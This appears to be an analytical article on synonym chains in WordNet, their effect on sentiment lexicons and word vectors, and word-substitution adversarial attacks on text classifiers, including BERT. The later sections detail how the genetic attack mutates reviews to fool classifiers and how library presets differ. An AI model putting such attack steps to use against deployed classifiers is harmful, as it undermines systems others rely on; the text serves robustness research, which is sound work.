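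They then turned the problem around. Since every word with a path to "good" also has one to "bad", they could compare the two distances. They called the resulting score EVA, for the evaluative factor:

EVA(w) = (d(w, bad) − d(w, good)) / d(good, bad)

The denominator is 4, the largest difference possible, so the score always lies between −1 and 1. Kamps and colleagues gave the example of "honest", which is six links from "bad" and two from "good", so its score is (6 − 2)/4 = 1.

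The table also includes the other words for which Kamps and Marx published distances, and the three words in the middle of the chain. The distances for these three follow from the chain, because any segment of a shortest path is also a shortest path.

| Word | Links to "good" | Links to "bad" | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| honest | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| proper | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| sound | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
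| noble | 4 | 5 | 0.25 |
| neat | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| heavy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| big | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| bad | 4 | 0 | −1 |

"Honest" and "proper" score 1, the same as "good". A score of 1 means that a word is four links farther from "bad" than from "good", so one of its shortest paths to "bad" goes through "good". "Sound" is closer to "good" than "honest" or "proper" is but scores only half as much, because its use for sleep gives it a shorter path to "bad" than the one through "good". Similarly, "big" has a fairly negative score because it can describe rages and shocks. The score therefore depends partly on a word's other senses, including ones unrelated to approval.

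Kamps and Marx expected EVA only to separate mostly positive words from mostly negative and neutral ones, and did not present it as an exact scale. They scored a text by adding up the scores of its words, counting any word outside the component as zero. In a first trial on messages from internet discussion sites, the totals were unreliable for single short texts, some of which contained few or none of the scored adjectives. Errors seemed to cancel out over larger collections, although the scores leaned positive.

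They also calculated the average EVA score of the 5,410 adjectives in the component, which was −0.0089. They saw this as indirect evidence that "good" and "bad" are true psychological opposites at equal distances from a neutral point, which Osgood had been unable to show. But the average shows only that the two words are about equally central in the network, even though "good" has 35 synonyms in WordNet and "bad" only 15. Multiplied by 4, it means that these adjectives are on average 0.04 links closer to "bad" than to "good". Any two equally central words would give an average near zero, whether or not they were opposites.

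Kamps and Marx also observed that the scores for evaluation, potency and activity all covered the same 5,410 adjectives. This is because searches from any two words in the same component always end with the same list. They thought that this group had a special status and called its members "words with attitude", but the synsets in the chain above also bring in "wakeless" and "gravid", which express no obvious attitude.

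For potency and activity, they used the same formula with "strong" and "weak", or "active" and "passive", in place of "good" and "bad". Their activity score of 0.09 for "proper" casts a little doubt on the distance of 12. With a denominator of 12, the nearest possible score is 1/12, or 0.08. Since 1/11 is 0.09, either the example contains an error or the distance in that calculation was 11.

### The test against human judgments

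Kamps and colleagues tested the scores against the General Inquirer, a content-analysis system with hand-made word lists for Osgood's three factors. At least three judges had decided which factors applied to each word. Kamps and colleagues took the adjectives found in both these lists and the WordNet component, and counted how often the score and the list agreed on direction. They treated a score of exactly 0 as neutral. In a second version, they treated all scores from −0.25 to 0.25 as neutral, which left fewer words to test.

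| Factor | Words | Agreement | Agreement with the neutral band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 349 | 68.19% | 76.72% |
| Evaluation, extended list | 667 | 67.32% | 76.38% |
| Potency | 419 | 71.36% | 76.61% |
| Activity | 173 | 61.85% | 78.73% |

For evaluation, 238 of the 349 words (68.19%) were classified correctly, which is clearly better than guessing. A program that called every word negative would be right about 53% of the time if the test adjectives had the same mix as the General Inquirer's original list, which has 765 positive and 873 negative words. Comparing the two distances therefore recovers some information about approval that the distance to "good" alone had mostly lost.

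For the other factors, the score has little or no advantage over always giving the more common answer. The lists contain 1,474 strong words and 647 weak ones, so always answering "strong" would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 71.36% for the score. Always answering "active" would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 61.85% for the score. Again, this assumes that the tested adjectives were divided in the same way as the full lists, but Kamps and colleagues did not report how they were divided.

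The neutral band improves all four figures, but it does not remove the same words from each test. Evaluation scores move in steps of a quarter, so the band leaves out words, such as "noble" at 0.25, whose two distances are equal or differ by one link. Activity scores move in steps of a twelfth, so the band leaves out every word whose distances differ by three links or fewer, which may partly explain why activity improves the most. Without the number of words that remained, it is hard to say how useful the higher percentages are. An accuracy of 77% on half of the words may be less useful than 68% on all of them.

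Kamps and colleagues pointed out that WordNet's compilers included all the adjective pairs from Osgood's rating scales in their first set of words, which is one reason it is not too surprising that WordNet contains this information.

### Are opposites closer than other words?

Kamps and Marx called the short distance between "good" and "bad" remarkable and explained it partly by the very wide range of things both adjectives apply to. WordNet 1.7 gave "good" 25 senses and "bad" 14, and each sense can link the word to more words. Kamps and Marx also compared the result with the small-world problem, the finding that short chains of acquaintances connect most people. If most common words are only a few links apart, a short path between two opposites needs no special explanation.

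The survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) notes that words with several senses tend to shorten distances in WordNet. This applies to all pairs of words, so we cannot infer from it whether opposites are closer together than other pairs.

They may be, because antonyms belong to the same area of meaning, as Paradis and colleagues argued. "Good" and "bad" can both describe teeth, weather and films, so they might also develop similar additional senses and share some neighbours.

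However, two words can belong to the same area of meaning without any chain of synonyms between them, and WordNet keeps opposites in separate synsets. If shared meaning had connected "good" to "bad", we would expect the chain to pass through words for quality or approval. Instead, it passes through senses related to sleep and either pregnancy or prodigious size, which looks more like an accident of words having many senses. The other four-link chains might look different, but Kamps and Marx did not print them.

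The three distances are also inconclusive about whether opposites are closer together than other adjectives. Gorman and Curran found an average of 9.5 links between adjectives in the largest component of WordNet 2.1, a slightly later edition. "Good" and "bad" (4 links) and "strong" and "weak" (6) are closer than that, while "active" and "passive" (12) are farther apart. Wolfram looked for paths between seemingly opposite words in a different dictionary and also found that "some chains are very short, others quite long".

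An average over all adjectives is also the wrong standard for "good" and "bad" because it includes many rare words at the edges of the network. "Good" has 35 synonyms, while the average adjective in Gorman and Curran's graph has about five, so "good" is likely to be closer than average to almost every other word. The most central words in the graph by Strori and colleagues were on average fewer than five links from the others. If "good" is similarly central among adjectives, we should expect it to be about four links from "bad". "Noble" is also four links from "good", and "big" is three, though neither is its opposite.

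The average distance from "good" to the other adjectives in the component would help a great deal in interpreting the four steps to "bad". The scripts must have calculated all these distances to produce the EVA scores, but Kamps and Marx published only a few examples. If the average were about four or five, the distance to "bad" would be ordinary, but if it were eight or nine, "bad" would be unusually close.

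Even this would settle only one case. A proper test would measure the distance between each pair of adjectives that WordNet marks as direct antonyms, and compare it with the distances between pairs that have the same numbers of senses and synonyms but are not opposites. If the antonyms were no closer than these matched pairs, the explanation by Kamps and Marx would be enough. If they were consistently closer, being opposites would itself matter. In that case, comparing them with pairs such as "big" and "wide", which are related but not opposites, would help show whether a shared area of meaning has the same effect.

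Most of the data for such a test is freely available. Netzschleuder's *WordNet relationships* (2020) is a network of 146,005 words and 656,999 links from WordNet 3.1. It gives the number of synsets for each word and labels each link with its relations, including synonymy and antonymy. A researcher could use the antonym labels to choose the pairs, then keep only the synonym links and measure the distances.

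The network has a single node for each spelling, so the noun and the adjective "light" share a node, and the labels on synonym links do not specify the part of speech. A path between two adjectives could therefore take a shortcut through a noun or a verb, which was impossible in the graph Kamps and Marx used. To keep the adjectives separate, the researcher would have to rebuild the synonym links from WordNet's original files.

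## Sentiment word lists grown from synonyms of synonyms

Programs that judge whether a text is favourable or unfavourable often rely on lists of positive and negative words. Compiling these lists by hand is slow, so in the 2000s several research groups tried seed expansion. They chose a few positive and negative words, called seeds, and had a program add the seeds' synonyms from WordNet, then the synonyms of those synonyms. Some words ended up in both lists.

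### How a word gets into both lists

Kim and Hovy described one such procedure in *Determining the Sentiment of Opinions* (2004). They chose 15 positive and 19 negative adjectives, and 23 positive and 21 negative verbs. For the adjectives, the expansion had four steps:

1. Add the synonyms of each positive word to the positive list.
2. Add the antonyms of each positive word to the negative list.
3. Do the same for the negative words, with the lists swapped.
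4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the longer lists.

For verbs, they used only synonyms. After two rounds, the list of 34 adjectives had grown to 5,880 positive and 6,233 negative ones. These totals probably include repeated words or words reached through looser links than synonymy, since the largest group of adjectives that Kamps and colleagues could connect through synonyms had only 5,427 members.

Common words such as "great", "strong", "take" and "get" appeared many times in both lists. To see how this can happen, suppose "good" and "bad" are the only seeds and the program can follow only the chain good, sound, heavy, big, bad.

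| Round | Added to the positive list | Added to the negative list |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | good | bad |
| 1 | sound | big |
| 2 | heavy | heavy |
| 3 | big | sound |
| 4 | bad | good |

"Heavy" is in both lists after two rounds, and after four rounds the lists are identical. If two seeds are d links apart, their lists overlap once the number of rounds is at least d/2. For "good" and "bad", that takes two rounds, which is how many Kim and Hovy ran. Adding seeds can make the lists overlap sooner, because one positive seed close to one negative seed is enough, and 15 positive and 19 negative adjectives form 285 positive-negative pairs.

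The synsets behind this chain may also explain why "great" was in the negative list. "Great" shares the pregnancy synset with "big", and "big" shares another synset with "bad", so two rounds starting from "bad" would reach "great".

### Letting the synonyms vote

Kim and Hovy considered discarding the words that were in both lists, but decided to measure how strongly each word belonged to either one. The simpler of their two formulas scores a word w for a list c:

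score(w, c) = P(c) × (number of w's synonyms in c) / (number of words in c)

P(c) is the number of words in c divided by the total for both lists. The size of c therefore cancels out, and the word goes to whichever list contains more of its synonyms. The other formula, used for the results below, multiplies probabilities instead of adding up synonyms.

They interpreted the scores as the strength of a word's sentiment. "Afraid" scored 0.9999 negative and "abysmal" only 0.62, which seems the wrong way round, since "abysmal" is harsher. The score appears to measure how consistently a word's synonyms fall in one list, and "abysmal" may have some synonyms that describe depth.

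For 231 test adjectives, the program agreed with one human judge 68.4% of the time and with another 68.6%, counting positive and neutral as the same answer. Random labels agreed with the judges 58% to 59% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 89% of the time on a set twice as large. When Kim and Hovy added another 231 hand-labelled adjectives to the seeds, agreement rose to 75.7% and 77.9%. These gains of 7.3 and 9.3 points were almost as large as the program's original gain of about 10 points over random labels.

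### Weights that fall with distance

In *Large-Scale Sentiment Analysis*, a 2008 patent application for a system that tracks opinion in news and blogs, Godbole, Skiena and Srinivasaiah tried to correct for drift directly. They had found four chains of WordNet synonyms from "bad" to "good", each three hops long, whereas Kamps and Marx had found a distance of four. The difference may come from a later release of WordNet or from looser links, or Godbole and colleagues may have counted the words between the two ends instead of the links.

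In their method, a path of d links from a seed contributes

score = 1 / cᵈ

where c is a constant greater than 1. Synonyms keep the seed's sign and antonyms reverse it. The program adds up the contributions of all paths to a word. The next table applies this rule to the same five-word chain, counting only the direct path from each seed.

| Word | Links from "good" | Links from "bad" | Score without decay (c = 1) | Score with c = 2 |
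|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 1 | 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375 |
| heavy | 2 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 |
| big | 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/8 − 1/2 = −0.375 |

All three words look neutral without decay. Adding decay makes "sound" positive and "big" negative, but "heavy" stays at zero for any value of c.

Decay is less effective when a program adds up every path. Adjectives in the main WordNet component have about five links each, so the number of paths grows roughly fivefold with each step, but c = 2 only halves the weight of each path. The longer paths together can then outweigh the shorter ones.

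Many of these paths also rest on the same evidence. The pregnancy synset has eight members, so "heavy" and "big" are connected by a direct link and by six two-link paths through the other members. With c = 2, the direct link contributes 1/2 and the two-link paths contribute 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, although all seven come from a single judgement by WordNet's compilers.

### Cutting suspicious chains

Godbole and colleagues suspected that a path alternating between positive and negative words is probably spurious. Their program therefore makes two passes. The first gives every word a provisional score. The second counts the sign changes along each path and ignores any path with more changes than a set threshold.

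In the example with c = 2, the path from "good" to "big" starts among positive words and ends at a negative one, so its sign changes once. If the threshold is zero, the program ignores this path, and the score for "big" goes from −0.375 to −0.5. A threshold of one would allow the path, and probably also Borgmann's chain from "ugly" to "beautiful", which changes from insulting words to complimentary ones only once. Counting sign changes is therefore better at detecting chains that switch back and forth than chains that move steadily to the opposite meaning.

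Another option is to mark certain words as neutral and stop sentiment from passing through them. Blocking "heavy" would break the five-word chain. But someone has to choose which words to block, and if several short chains connect "good" and "bad", blocking a word on one of them leaves the others open.

Godbole and colleagues also used only the most common senses of each word, which WordNet lists first. Even so, more than 18,000 words were within five hops of one set of seeds. They discarded words with scores near the middle as ambiguous, then compared the rest with lists by Janyce Wiebe. Of the 1,336 words in two hand-made lists, 1,017 had the same sign in the program's lists, 26 had the opposite sign, and 293 were missing. The signs matched for 97.5% of the words found in both. Against two lists that Wiebe had generated automatically, 83% matched, but some of the disagreements were errors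 in Wiebe's lists, one of which listed "compassionate" as negative.

### Antonyms as negative evidence

An antonym link can counteract drift because a program can use it to put two words on opposite sides. With "good" as the only seed and c = 2, the four-link synonym chain contributes +1/16 to the score of "bad". The direct antonym link contributes −1/2, so the total is about −0.44 and "bad" is correctly placed in the negative list.

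When both "good" and "bad" are seeds, the same link leaves the score of "heavy" at zero, because the extra path from "good" through its antonym "bad" to "heavy" contributes −1/8 and the matching path from "bad" through "good" contributes +1/8.

Antonym links can also spread an error to the other list. If "heavy" gets into the positive list by mistake, its antonym "light" goes into the negative list, although neither word expresses approval or disapproval when it refers to weight. Two antonym links in a row can switch senses, as synonym links can. "Heavy" is the opposite of "light", and "light" is the opposite of "dark", so reversing the sign twice would give "heavy" and "dark" the same sentiment for no good reason.

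WordNet's antonym links also miss many contrasting pairs. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) examined questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, that ask for the word that contrasts most with a given one. WordNet listed fewer than 10% of the contrasting pairs as antonyms. Pairs such as "tropical" and "cold" clearly contrast, but people do not usually think of them as opposites. For most such pairs, a program has no direct antonym link to counter a misleading synonym chain.

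### Averaging over many paths

Label propagation combines evidence from all of a word's neighbours. Positive seeds start at 1, negative seeds at −1 and all other words at 0. In each round, every word takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, and the program then resets the seeds. *Building a Sentiment Summarizer for Local Service Reviews* (Blair-Goldensohn, Hannan and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that used a word list to summarise reviews of businesses such as restaurants and hotels. According to *The viability of web-derived polarity lexicons* (Velikovich, Blair-Goldensohn and colleagues, 2010), the list had 12,310 entries and came from label propagation over synonym and antonym links in WordNet.

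Velikovich and colleagues had trouble with label propagation when they built a much larger network from four billion web pages, linking phrases that occurred in similar contexts. The network had dense clusters of names, such as those of actors and companies. If a cluster picked up some sentiment, the many paths inside it amplified the score, and the sentiment lists filled up with names. To prevent this, they counted only the strongest path from each seed to each phrase. Every link had a weight of at most 1, and they multiplied the weights along a path, which gave long paths little influence. They also set a maximum path length.

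Every link in the WordNet chain from "good" to "bad" is correct in some sense, so high-quality links alone do not prevent drift, although they were the reason label propagation was thought safe on WordNet. Averaging helps only if accurate paths outnumber misleading ones.

Hassan, Abu-Jbara and colleagues (2014), in *A Random Walk–Based Model for Identifying Semantic Orientation*, used random walks instead. A walker starts at an unlabelled word and keeps moving to a random neighbour until it reaches a seed. The hitting time h(w) is the average number of steps this takes from word w. It is zero if w is already a seed, and otherwise

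h(w) = 1 + Σ p(w, v) h(v)

where p(w, v) is the probability of stepping from w to its neighbour v. The program calculates one hitting time for the positive seeds and another for the negative seeds, and the shorter one determines the label. If the two are too close, it can call the word neutral.

On the five-word chain, a walker starting at "sound" takes 7 steps on average to reach "good" and 15 to reach "bad", so "sound" is positive. From "heavy", the walker takes 12 steps on average to reach either word. Words in a real network have many more links, so the walker seldom takes a single stray link, and that link has less influence.

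Hassan and colleagues tested the method on 4,206 positive and negative words from the General Inquirer, after removing some ambiguous ones. It was right for 93.1% of the words when the program could use nine tenths of the labelled words as seeds, and for 82.1% with only 14 seeds. Label propagation scored 88.4% and 74.8%. They also compared several methods on adjectives alone:

| Method | Accuracy on adjectives |
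|---|---|
| Shortest paths to "good" and "bad" | 68.8% |
| Copying the label of a known synonym, or reversing that of a known antonym | 72.8% |
| Label propagation | 84.8% |
| Random walks | 88.8% |

The figure for shortest paths excludes words with a score of zero, and drops to about 61% if these count as errors. That method also uses only two seeds, so averaging alone does not explain its gap with random walks. The copying method, which Hu and Liu developed in 2004, can use all available seeds. It was still 16 points behind random walks, which suggests that combining many paths works better than relying on a single link. However, the test was easier than Kim and Hovy's because it contained no neutral words.

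Limiting the length of the walks helped even with averaging. Accuracy dropped by up to one percentage point when Hassan and colleagues allowed more than 30 steps. Walks from ambiguous words were then long enough to reach seeds of the opposite kind, whereas a lower limit ended them before they reached any seed.

### Separating senses

Another approach is to give each sense of a word its own sentiment. Bond and Choo (2022), in *Sense and Sentiment*, found that, as expected, synonyms tended to have similar sentiment and antonyms opposite sentiment. They used this pattern to build a version of WordNet with sentiment scores.

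Separating senses completely would also stop the list from growing, because synonym links between senses connect only senses in the same synset. A program therefore needs other relations between synsets, or links between words and their senses. Kang, Feng and colleagues used links between words and senses in ConnotationWordNet in 2014. They put both in one network and worked out their sentiment together, so a word could have a different label from one of its senses.

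### Recent word lists

Some researchers still expand word lists through synonyms. *Expanding Vietnamese SentiWordNet to Improve Performance of Vietnamese Sentiment Analysis Models* (Tran, Bui and Tran, 2025) starts from clearly positive and clearly negative words, adds synonyms to the same set and antonyms to the opposite one, and scores further words by comparing them with both sets. Using the expanded list alongside PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model, raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.91 to 0.93 on a set of product reviews. The paper does not report a result for the original list of 1,017 words on these reviews, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the expansion.

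Other recent methods keep the seeds but learn the remaining scores from text. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) uses ten pairs of antonyms as seeds and scores the words in a collection of reviews against them. *A New Semisupervised Technique for Polarity Analysis using Masked Language Models* (2026) describes a method that scores every word in a collection of texts, either by how similar its vector is to the seeds' vectors or by how likely the seeds are to occur in the same contexts.

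These methods avoid synonym chains, but opposites often occur in similar contexts. Mohammad and colleagues found that strongly contrasting words occurred, on average, in even more similar contexts than synonyms did. One attempt to correct this is counter-fitting, which moves the vectors of listed antonyms apart.

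## An attack that can replace the same word more than once

Counter-fitting also became a tool for attacking text classifiers. An attacker who swaps words needs synonyms, and can find them for a large vocabulary by taking the words with the nearest word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). A well-known attack from 2018 chose its replacements this way, but it could also replace a word it had already substituted, and so follow a synonym chain inside a sentence.

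### Why opposites have similar vectors

Programs usually learn word vectors from large collections of text, on the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, pointed out that words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

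Antonyms also often appear together. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, searched 17.7 million sentences of American English for pairs of related words from WordNet. Among adjectives, 97% of antonym pairs shared a sentence significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 76% of synonym pairs. Antonyms were also slightly closer together, averaging 14 words apart compared with 17 for synonyms. Words that appear close together have many of the same words around them, which may make their vectors even more similar, although Cao and colleagues did not test this.

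### Pushing listed opposites apart

Counter-fitting starts with finished vectors and moves them to reduce a total cost. The distance d between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If d′ is the distance after the move, then with the settings that Mrkšić and colleagues chose, the cost is

Σ max(0, 1 − d′) over listed antonyms + Σ d′ over listed synonyms + Σ max(0, d′ − d) over original neighbours

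The first sum penalises antonyms that are less than a right angle apart, and the second penalises any distance between synonyms. The third penalises words that started out very close together and have moved apart, to preserve the information the original vectors held from training on text. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

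The lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The antonym pairs included at most 25,604 different words, so at least 66% of the vocabulary had no listed antonym. Counter-fitting can still help with unlisted pairs. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 pairs whose similarity was badly wrong in the original vectors. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, including five that were on neither list, but the vectors for "bride" and "groom" were still too similar.

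The cost also has no term that would break up a chain. According to *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart without considering how each pair relates to other words. It can move "good" away from "bad" and leave a series of closely spaced words between them. The third sum favours this because it keeps words that were originally neighbours close together.

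### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used counter-fitted vectors to attack a classifier of film reviews. The attacker could submit texts and see the classifier's answers and confidence, but knew nothing about its inner workings. The basic operation, a mutation, changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
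2. Find its eight nearest neighbours and discard any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding words best according to a language model, a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is.
4. Insert the one that most increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

The attack starts by making 60 copies of the review, each with one mutation. If none of them fools the classifier, it keeps the copy that came closest and replaces the others with "children". To make each child, it picks two parents, favouring those that came closest to fooling the classifier, takes each word at random from either parent (crossover), and then mutates the result. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations or if it changes more than 20% of the words.

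The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeated mutation without crossover succeeded on only 52%. In one negative review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, along with "kids" to "youngsters" and "considered" to "regarded". The classifier went from 78% confidence that the review was negative to 60% confidence that it was positive.

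Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found in *Searching for a Search Method* that simpler search methods, which take the best available replacement at each step, were often both faster and more successful than the genetic attack's search. The attack's rules for choosing synonyms stayed in use longer, because Jia and colleagues based their substitution sets on them.

### How one step becomes several

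Each mutation after the first generation starts from a sentence that the attack has already changed. If the attack picks a word that is already a replacement, it looks up the neighbours of that replacement, not those of the original word. The distance limit of 0.5 applies to each step separately. The following example uses invented distances and is not output from the attack.

| Replacements so far | Sentence | Distance from the previous word | Distance from "good" |
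|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a good film | – | 0 |
| 1 | a decent film | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | a passable film | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | a mediocre film | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | a poor film | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Every replacement is within the limit, but the last sentence means nearly the opposite of the first. If the classifier labels "a poor film" as negative, this counts as a successful attack, although the classifier is right. Such attacks rely on the assumption that the correct label never changes, but a chain like this one changes it.

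This chain moves gradually along a scale of quality. A chain can also switch between senses of a word, because each word has a single vector for all its senses, just as it has one node in a synonym graph.

If each step covers a distance of at most d, then k steps can cover up to k × d. A limit of 0.5 per step therefore allows a distance of up to 1 after two steps and 1.5 after three. The bound is slightly lower for counter-fitted vectors, which typically have length 1 and so lie on a sphere. A step of 0.5 on that sphere turns the vector by about 29 degrees, so three steps can turn it by up to 87 degrees and four by up to 116. Counter-fitting is designed to keep antonyms at least 90 degrees apart, and an antonym at 90 degrees could be reached in four steps but not in three.

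The attack can reach these upper limits only if there are words in the right places along the way. Jia and colleagues found "good" and "bad" in one class of 19,122 words when they merged all linked words, so some chain of neighbours connects the two, but they did not give the chain's length. The attack might not be able to follow it in both directions, because one word can be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. These links can therefore be one-way, like those in Eckler's dictionary.

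The other limits in the attack do little to prevent long chains. A single position could receive up to 20 replacements, one when the attack makes the first copies and one in each later generation. The 20% limit appears to count the words that differ from the original, so replacing the same word again would not count toward it. The language model checks whether a word fits its surroundings, and "poor" fits before "film" as well as "good" does.

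### An attack without clear limits

When Jia and colleagues built on this procedure in 2019, they objected that replacing the same word several times leads to semantic drift. They also objected that the attack had a "hard-to-define attack surface", meaning that it was difficult to say which sentences it could produce.

The second problem would remain even if no word changed twice, because the attack uses the language model to test each replacement in the current version of the sentence. Suppose a review mentions "heavy rain". "Strong rain" might fail this test, but if the attack first changes "rain" to "storm", "strong storm" might pass. One replacement can therefore allow or block another, so the order of the changes matters. Finding out whether the attack could reach a particular sentence requires looking for a sequence of changes in which every step passes all the tests.

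Crossover makes the range even less clear. Yoo and colleagues noted that the original attack did not check whether the sentences crossover produced still met the constraints. For example, a child could combine "strong" from one parent with "rain" from the other, even though the language model would have rejected "strong rain".

A certificate needs a set of sentences defined in advance, so Jia and colleagues could not let the allowed sentences depend on the steps an attack took.

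### What the human check measured

Alzantot and colleagues checked whether their altered reviews kept the original meaning. They asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, slightly closer to "very similar" than the midpoint of 2.5.

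The first result is good evidence that most of the altered reviews kept their overall sentiment. It is weaker evidence that individual words kept their meaning, because a review contains many clues to the writer's opinion. If one "good" became "poor" in a 100-word review otherwise full of praise, readers would probably still call it positive. We also can't tell from the volunteers' answers how much of the 7.7% disagreement the attack caused, since people might have disagreed with some of the labels even if the reviews had been unaltered.

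Neither result distinguishes words that changed once from words that changed several times. Alzantot and colleagues reported the share of words that differed from the original, which is the same whether a word was replaced once or five times. If repeated replacement was rare in the 100 reviews, the check provides almost no evidence about its effect. If it was common, the check suggests that it seldom reversed the sentiment of a whole review. Sorting the reviews by the largest number of replacements at any one position would have shown how common it was.

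The procedure as published can therefore produce the semantic drift that Jia and colleagues objected to, but no one has measured how often it did.

### Two repairs

Jia and colleagues changed the rules to measure every replacement against the original sentence and to forbid a second replacement at the same position. Before the attack begins, their program lists the allowed words for each position. A word is allowed if it is one of the original word's neighbours and putting it in the original text does not lower the text's probability under the language model too much. These lists, called substitution sets, stay the same throughout the attack.

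Either repair would stop the chain from "good" to "poor". If the program measures distances from "good", only "decent" is within 0.5. If it forbids second replacements, the attack can replace "good" only once, with one of its neighbours. But forbidding second replacements does not fix the "heavy rain" problem, because the program could still run the language-model test on "strong" beside a word that the attack has already changed. To make the range of the attack clear, the program also has to use the original sentence for that test.

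The repaired attack still reduced the accuracy of three normally trained film-review classifiers to between 6.9% and 9.6%. One of them had an accuracy of 89% on unaltered reviews. An attack can therefore defeat ordinary classifiers without using synonyms of synonyms. These results do not show how much the repairs weakened the attack, because it also ran for 40 generations instead of 20 and could change every word.

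The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues supports this. They let every search method change each word only once, and also checked the constraints after crossover. With WordNet synonyms, the genetic algorithm still fooled BERT, a widely used language model, on 62.1% of the business reviews they tried.

### The same attack in different software

Many researchers run attacks from ready-made software instead of writing their own. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a library that builds each attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. The library came with 16 published attacks, six of which take their replacements from counter-fitted vectors.

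TextAttack offers both repairs as separate options. According to its *Constraints API Reference*, one setting determines whether a constraint compares a new text with the original or with "the most recent text" it came from. The limit on distances between word vectors uses the original by default. A separate constraint, "RepeatModification", prevents a second change to the same word, but only if the user or the attack's preset includes it.

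TextAttack's preset for the attack by Alzantot and colleagues forbids changing the same word twice, but it measures distances and language-model scores against the current text, so it avoids word chains but still has the "heavy rain" problem. The preset based on Jia and colleagues uses TextAttack's options for fixing both problems.

OpenAttack, another library, has its own version of the genetic attack. It looks up the neighbours of each original word once, at the start. It picks unchanged words first, but may change a word again once it has changed every word it can. Repeated changes don't form a chain of synonyms, because each replacement comes from the original word's list.

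A third preset still allows chains. It reproduces the Improved Genetic Algorithm, which Wang, Jin and He published in 2019. TextAttack's version can replace each word up to five times, and each replacement must be within a distance of 0.5 of the current word. Five replacements can turn a vector by up to 145 degrees, well over the 90 degrees that counter-fitting aims for between antonyms. The preset also has no language-model filter.

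| Version | Distance measured from | Second change to a word | Word chains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, as published | current word | allowed | yes |
| Jia and colleagues | original word | forbidden | no |
| TextAttack, genetic attack | current word | forbidden | no |
| OpenAttack, genetic attack | original word | only after all other eligible words have changed | no |
| TextAttack, Improved Genetic Algorithm | current word | allowed, up to five replacements in all | yes |

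Results reported for "the genetic attack" could therefore come from several different versions of it, so readers need to know which software and settings an evaluation used. More recent work on certificates is clearer. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, from 2025, and Bouri and colleagues' *S-GBT*, from 2026, both use fixed substitution sets, which do not allow a second step. The Improved Genetic Algorithm could go outside these sets and so fool a certified classifier without contradicting its certificate.

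## Merging linked words: the class that contains both "good" and "bad"

With fixed substitution sets, an attack can no longer follow a chain of synonyms, but the sets still overlap. "Decent" may be in the set for "good", and "passable" in the set for "decent". Jia and colleagues considered a defence that gives all neighbouring words the same code, which the classifier receives in place of the word. Swapping "good" for "decent" would then leave the classifier's input unchanged, so its answer could not change, and no search or proof would be needed to show this. But they found that "good" and "bad" would also have to share a code.

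### Which words have to share a code

Jia and colleagues used the genetic attack's neighbour rule, which gives each word up to eight nearby words in a counter-fitted space and leaves some words with none. Similar rules are still in use. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) defines synonyms this way, and Bouri and colleagues used up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5.

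If every word must have the same code as each of its neighbours, then all words joined by a chain of links must share a code, so each connected component has a single code. Giving each component its own code meets the requirement, so the components are the smallest classes that work. One-way links make no difference, because if one word has the same code as another, the reverse is also true.

Jia and colleagues built these classes by taking the transitive closure of the neighbour relation for 50,000 words. The table's figures for the smaller classes come from subtraction.

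| Group | Words | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class | 19,122 | 38% |
| All smaller classes together | 6,489 | 13% |
| Words with no neighbours | 24,389 | 49% |

The largest class contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the 30,878 words outside this class, 79% had no neighbours. Three quarters of the words with at least one neighbour were in the largest class.

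The language model that Jia and colleagues used to filter substitutions would not easily break up this class. The filter's decision on a replacement may vary from sentence to sentence, but a word's code is the same in every sentence. Two neighbours therefore need the same code if the filter accepts the swap in even one sentence.

### What a sentiment classifier would lose

After the merger, "the film was good" and "the film was terrible" would be the same input. The classifier would have to give them the same label, so it would get one of them wrong, however much training data it had.

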